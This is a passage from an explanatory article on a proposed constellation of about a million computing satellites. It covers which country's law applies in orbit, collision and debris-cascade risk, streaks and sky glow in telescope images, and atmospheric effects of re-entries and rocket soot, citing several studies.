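### Which country's law applies in orbit

A computer in orbit is still subject to national law, although no country owns the space above it. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the country that registers a satellite keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it, so a US-registered satellite remains under American authority while it passes over Brazil or China. Article VI also requires the United States to authorize and supervise what its private companies do in space.

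Registration gives a country the right to apply its laws in orbit, but its legislature may still have to extend them there. The US Congress did so for patents in 1990, so a company can't avoid an American patent by using the invention on an American satellite. Other laws apply wherever the computer is. European data protection law, for example, covers companies that offer services to people in the European Union, even if the data is stored elsewhere.

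This limits the regulatory advantage that Casado described. An operator in orbit would escape local zoning and many state limits on data centers, but not federal law. Starmind also wouldn't suit a government that wants its data under its own jurisdiction, because an American satellite is legally much like an American building. That government could register its own satellites, so the treaty doesn't require it to keep its computing on the ground. But a small country that needs only a few racks would probably find a building at home much easier to manage.

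The United States also takes on risk from Starmind. A 1972 convention makes the countries that launch a satellite liable for any damage it does on the ground, and for damage in orbit if they were at fault. Gregory Radisic, a lawyer who teaches space law at Bond University, told Newsweek that the people who wrote existing space law did not have constellations of this size in mind. He argues that one country shouldn't use its own licensing system to decide matters that affect everyone, and that new international rules may be necessary.

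Smith reports that in its ruling the commission treated effects on the environment and astronomy as outside its jurisdiction. The American Astronomical Society replied that no other licensing agency can take those effects into account.

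## Studies of collisions, the night sky and re-entry

Even if operators get licenses, side effects could limit how much computing moves to orbit. Debris can destroy the operators' own satellites. Harm to astronomy and the atmosphere mostly affects other people, so it would limit the number of satellites only if governments acted on it.

### How crowded the orbits would be

Low orbit now holds about 15,000 working satellites. It held about 2,000 in May 2019, according to Hainaut's *Large or bright satellite constellations* (2026). The paper counts over 32,000 objects when dead satellites and tracked debris are included. Low orbit also contains more than a million pieces of debris between 1 and 10 centimeters across, according to *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026).

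In March, SpaceX filed a representative layout for 998,240 computing satellites. Half would fly in dawn-dusk orbits, in 44 rings of more than 11,000 satellites each. Each ring would be about 45,000 kilometers around, so its satellites would be 4 kilometers apart, or about half a second of flight. The rings would be grouped in two bands, with less than 2 kilometers vertically between neighboring rings in a band. The other half of the satellites would fly in orbits tilted about 30 degrees to the equator, without constant sunlight.

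All dawn-dusk orbits lie close to the day-night line, so operators that want constant sunlight have to share a narrow band. SpaceX, Blue Origin and Starcloud want to use it, and the startup Cowboy Space wants to put 20,000 satellites there. In *Rings in the Sky*, Boley, Lawler and Rein (2026) reconstruct the layouts from company filings. They expect the satellites in some SpaceX and Blue Origin rings to travel north on the dawn side, and those in other rings to travel north on the dusk side. Satellites in opposite rings would pass almost head-on above the equator, at nearly 15 kilometers per second, separated only by height.

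SpaceX replies that its satellites would occupy 0.005% of the space between altitudes of 500 and 2,000 kilometers, leaving room for several systems of the same size. It gets this figure by drawing a tube 1 kilometer wide around each orbit. The arithmetic is right, but only satellites under control stay in their tubes. A dead satellite sinks slowly through all the orbits below it, and fragments scatter much more widely.

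### How one breakup can cause others

Objects in low orbit typically collide at about 10 kilometers per second. At that speed, a 100-gram fragment carries as much energy as a kilogram of TNT. If it shatters a satellite, the new fragments can shatter others. After two satellites collided 790 kilometers up in 2009, the debris spread to heights between 200 and 1,700 kilometers, according to *Space Sustainability* (2026).

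Thin air gradually slows fragments until they burn up. If collisions create fragments faster than the air removes them, their number keeps growing. This is called the Kessler syndrome, after one of the NASA scientists who described it in 1978. It is much slower than films suggest. Thiele, Heiland and colleagues write in *An Orbital House of Cards* (2025) that the first phase takes decades to centuries to develop, and that some researchers think it has already begun.

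In *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations*, Lewis (2026) calculates how many satellites an operator can maintain at a given height before this happens. His model accounts for satellites avoiding collisions and being disposed of at the end of their lives. Above the lower of its two thresholds, the number of fragments tends to rise to a new stable level, and above the higher one it tends to grow without limit.

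Lewis calculates that Starmind exceeds the higher threshold even in an orbit that contains nothing else. He got the same result for satellites like today's Starlinks and for satellites with the 3,000 kilograms and 800 square meters that SpaceX has stated for Starmind. For Starlink-sized satellites at 700 kilometers, the higher threshold he calculates is 16,824. SpaceX's layout has about 245,000 satellites in dawn-dusk orbits just above that height, nearly 15 times as many.

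If that threshold became a legal limit, it would severely restrict computing at this height. At 175 kilowatts each, 16,824 satellites would supply about 3 gigawatts, or about 3% of all computing if computers on the ground used 100 gigawatts. The real limit would probably be lower, because larger satellites have lower thresholds. However, operators could use several heights and fly lower, where the air clears debris faster.

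"Without limit" refers to an infinite time, so the model doesn't show that Starmind would destroy itself within its working life. The thresholds are also less sharp than they look. *Stochastic Dynamics of Low Earth Orbit Near Full Capacity* (2026) shows mathematically that random fluctuations in collisions can start a runaway without any fixed threshold. Lewis mainly criticizes regulators for judging risk one satellite at a time, and for counting a satellite's risk of hitting a large object as zero while it can maneuver.

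### How much depends on dodging

*Collision frequency among non maneuverable objects* (2026) cites a count of about 50,000 avoidance maneuvers by Starlink satellites in the six months to May 2024. A year later, the six-month count was about 144,000, or roughly 40 maneuvers per satellite per year. At that rate, a million satellites would make more than one maneuver every second. The count is high partly because SpaceX uses a lower threshold of collision risk for moving its satellites than other operators do.

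Thiele and colleagues ask how long it would take for two objects to pass dangerously close if all maneuvers stopped, for example after a severe solar storm. They treat satellites as if they were gas molecules moving at random in a thin shell around the Earth:

rate = ½ × n² × A × v × V

Here n is the number of satellites per cubic kilometer, A is the target area, v is the typical speed at which two satellites meet, and V is the volume of the shell. For a target area of 300 square meters, or a pass within about 10 meters, the formula gives one dangerous pass every 11 days in the busiest shell in June 2025. Including the other heights and the debris shortens the interval to 5.5 days, compared with 164 days in January 2018.

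The rate of dangerous passes rises with the square of the number of satellites. SpaceX's layout puts about 250,000 satellites into tilted orbits between 686 and 718 kilometers, and the same formula gives one such pass every three to four minutes. This overstates the risk in the first hours after a failure, because the satellites need time to drift out of their orderly pattern. But it shows that a constellation of this size would depend on nearly uninterrupted control.

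SpaceX reported in March that it had only one inactive satellite in orbit after more than 20,000 satellite-years of operation. Boley and colleagues put the share of Starlinks that fail in orbit at about 1%. Both figures can be right, because Starlinks fly low enough for air drag to bring down a dead one within a few years. If SpaceX replaced 200,000 Starmind satellites a year and 1% failed in orbit, it would lose control of about 2,000 a year. Those at altitudes near 1,000 kilometers could stay up for decades.

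### What people would see

Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes. Lower numbers are brighter, and a difference of five magnitudes is a 100-fold difference in brightness. The faintest stars visible to the naked eye under a perfect sky are close to magnitude 7, which is also the brightness limit the International Astronomical Union recommends for satellites.

Dawn-dusk satellites are easiest to see in winter, when the sky is already dark but the ring above the day-night line is still in sunlight. Boley and colleagues simulated a 6 p.m. winter sky at 30 degrees latitude, roughly that of Cairo or New Orleans. They counted 79,000 SpaceX satellites brighter than magnitude 5 and at least 10 degrees above the horizon, compared with about 470 stars. In polar regions, part of the ring would be visible throughout the long winter night.

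These numbers apply if SpaceX does nothing to dim the satellites. The simulation treats each one as a ball with a cross-section of 800 square meters that reflects 20% of the light. This method matched the average brightness of early Starlinks. A satellite lit from the side 550 kilometers away would be brighter than magnitude 0 by the simulation's formula. Hainaut, who works at the European Southern Observatory, calculates that if SpaceX's satellites were magnitude 5 at that distance, people would see close to 2,000 of them an hour after sunset. At magnitude 7, almost all would be invisible to the naked eye.

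### What telescopes would lose

A satellite too faint to see with the naked eye still leaves a bright streak on a large telescope's image. In *The Impact of Orbital Data Centers*, Jangid, Rawls and colleagues (2026) simulated a year of observations at the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which repeatedly photographs the southern sky with the largest digital camera ever built. They modeled the orbits of SpaceX's satellites, identified the sunlit ones that crossed each image, and estimated how much light their panels, bodies and radiators would reflect.

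On the worst nights, up to 80% of images contained at least one streak. The yearly average was about 20%, because the Earth's shadow hides many satellites late at night. The team also tested a constellation one-tenth the size.

| Effect on Rubin's images | About 1,000,000 satellites | About 100,000 satellites |
|---|---|---|
| Images that lose no pixels | 82.2% | 82.4% |
| Images with a streak that saturates the detector | 6.4% | 6.2% |
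| Average loss of pixels at twilight | 6.9% | 2.3% |
| Loss in the worst single image | 96% | 87% |

Launching 90% fewer satellites hardly changes the number of damaged images. With the full constellation, a typical twilight image has about 100 streaks, so that reduction still leaves about ten. Twilight accounts for a quarter of Rubin's observations and is especially important for finding asteroids that approach the Earth. Astronomers typically need six separate observations to confirm a new object in the solar system, so losing a few can be enough to miss one.

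Brightness matters even more for Rubin, because a very bright streak creates ghost copies of itself elsewhere on the camera. Hainaut estimates that Rubin would lose 1% to 3% of each image early in the night if the satellites were magnitude 7, and at least 39% if they were brighter, at magnitude 6. Jangid and colleagues expect most of the satellites to be around magnitude 6 but calculate smaller losses, because they count the streaks and, for the brightest satellites, whole detectors as lost, but not the ghosts. One of the European Southern Observatory's telescopes would lose up to 28% of an image when pointed in the worst direction, even if the satellites were magnitude 7.

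The studies differ most on the general glow of the night sky. Jangid and colleagues find that satellites could make it more than ten times brighter near twilight. Hainaut finds an increase of at most 1.5%, but he assumes dimmer satellites, spreads those in dawn-dusk orbits around the globe and considers a darker hour. The estimates are too far apart for either to be relied on yet.

Hainaut recommends keeping the total below about 100,000 satellites, all fainter than magnitude 7, so that telescopes lose no more time to them than to technical faults. If all 100,000 were 175-kilowatt computing satellites and computers on the ground used 100 gigawatts, about 15% of all computing would be in orbit.

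### What SpaceX has done about brightness

SpaceX has given Starlinks coatings that reflect sunlight away from the Earth, and it adjusts the angle of their panels. These measures have helped, but Jangid and colleagues write that most satellites are still brighter than the recommended limit. Starmind's satellites would have about 20 times the area of the Starlink that Lewis used for comparison, so making them as dim as even a Starlink would be difficult.

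SpaceX nevertheless made magnitude 7 its goal for Starmind. It is testing ways to shade the satellites' bodies, radiators and panels or turn them away from observers. It has also worked with US radio observatories to turn antennas away from telescopes, and it reports no harmful incidents from Starlink. Interference with infrared astronomy is a newer problem. The satellites' radiators glow in infrared light, and there is no widely accepted limit on that glow.

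The American Astronomical Society responded that nothing in SpaceX's filing resolved the harm to federally funded observatories. On November 25, the day the FCC gave its approval, the society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" (*FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*). It also said it was "gravely concerned about the future of federally funded astronomical research" (Brogan, 2026, *FCC approves 1 million data centers in space*).

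Jangid and colleagues suggest that astronomers could avoid some of the damage by pointing Rubin away from the brightest satellites, east in the evening and west in the morning, though this would restrict what it can study.

### What burning satellites leave behind

Replacing a million satellites every five years would also mean about 550 re-entries a day. At 3 tons each, about 1,600 tons of hardware would enter the atmosphere every day, or 600,000 tons a year. Meteoroids bring in roughly 5,000 to 16,000 tons a year, by recent estimates.

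A re-entering satellite compresses the air in front of it, which becomes hot enough to melt and vaporize metal. Aluminum vapor from the satellite reacts with oxygen to form tiny particles of aluminum oxide, which drift down toward the ozone layer. The particles absorb and scatter sunlight, and their surfaces may help chlorine destroy ozone.

Scientists have measured the first part of this process. In 2023 Daniel Murphy of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported that about 10% of the larger sulfuric acid particles they sampled from an aircraft in the stratosphere contained metals from satellites and rockets. In 2024 José Ferreira and colleagues at the University of Southern California used a model to estimate that a 250-kilogram satellite leaves about 30 kilograms of oxide. At the same ratio, Starmind would leave about 72,000 tons a year.

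In 2025, Christopher Maloney and colleagues simulated 10,000 tons a year and found that parts of the upper atmosphere could warm by up to 1.5 °C. Starmind's figure is seven times higher, but multiplying their result by seven would not give a reliable estimate of the warming. Computing satellites also contain more silicon and copper than the satellites in these models, and nobody knows what those materials would do in such quantities.

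### Rocket soot and carbon emissions

Rockets release soot directly into the stratosphere, where no rain washes it out, so it stays for years and absorbs sunlight. In a 2022 modeling study, Maloney and colleagues found that 10,000 tons of soot a year, about ten times what rockets emitted then, would warm parts of the stratosphere by 0.5 to 2 °C and thin the ozone layer. Starship burns methane, which should produce less soot than the Falcon 9's kerosene, but there are few measurements from flights. Replacing 600,000 tons of satellites a year would take 6,000 flights carrying 100 tons each. If each flight released 2 tons of soot, or about 0.2% of the methane on board, the total would be 12,000 tons a year, more than the amount in the model.

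In *Dirty Bits in Low-Earth Orbit* (2025), Robin Ohs and colleagues at Saarland University compared emissions from computing in orbit and on the ground over the whole life of the hardware. They concluded that computing in orbit causes up to ten times as much carbon pollution, mainly because of launch and re-entry. SpaceX says orbital data centers are the most environmentally responsible way to meet demand for AI, because they need no fossil-fuel electricity, cooling water or large sites.

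A rough calculation for SpaceX's plan is more favorable. One Starship flight burns enough methane to produce about 3,000 tons of carbon dioxide. If a 3-ton satellite supplies 175 kilowatts, launching it emits about half a ton per kilowatt, compared with about 17 tons from running a kilowatt of computers on gas power for five years. This leaves out the manufacture of satellites and rockets, and the warming from soot and water vapor high in the atmosphere. The comparison depends heavily on how much computing each launched kilogram provides, and on whether the data center on Earth would have used gas or solar power.

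SpaceX acknowledges that scientists don't fully understand how re-entering satellites affect the atmosphere. It plans to start with far fewer than a million satellites, schedule some re-entries so that researchers can observe them, and adjust its plans if necessary. These observations would help establish what the satellites release, but they could miss delayed effects. Ferreira and colleagues estimate that the oxide particles may take up to 30 years to sink to the ozone layer, while the license requires the full constellation by 2040.
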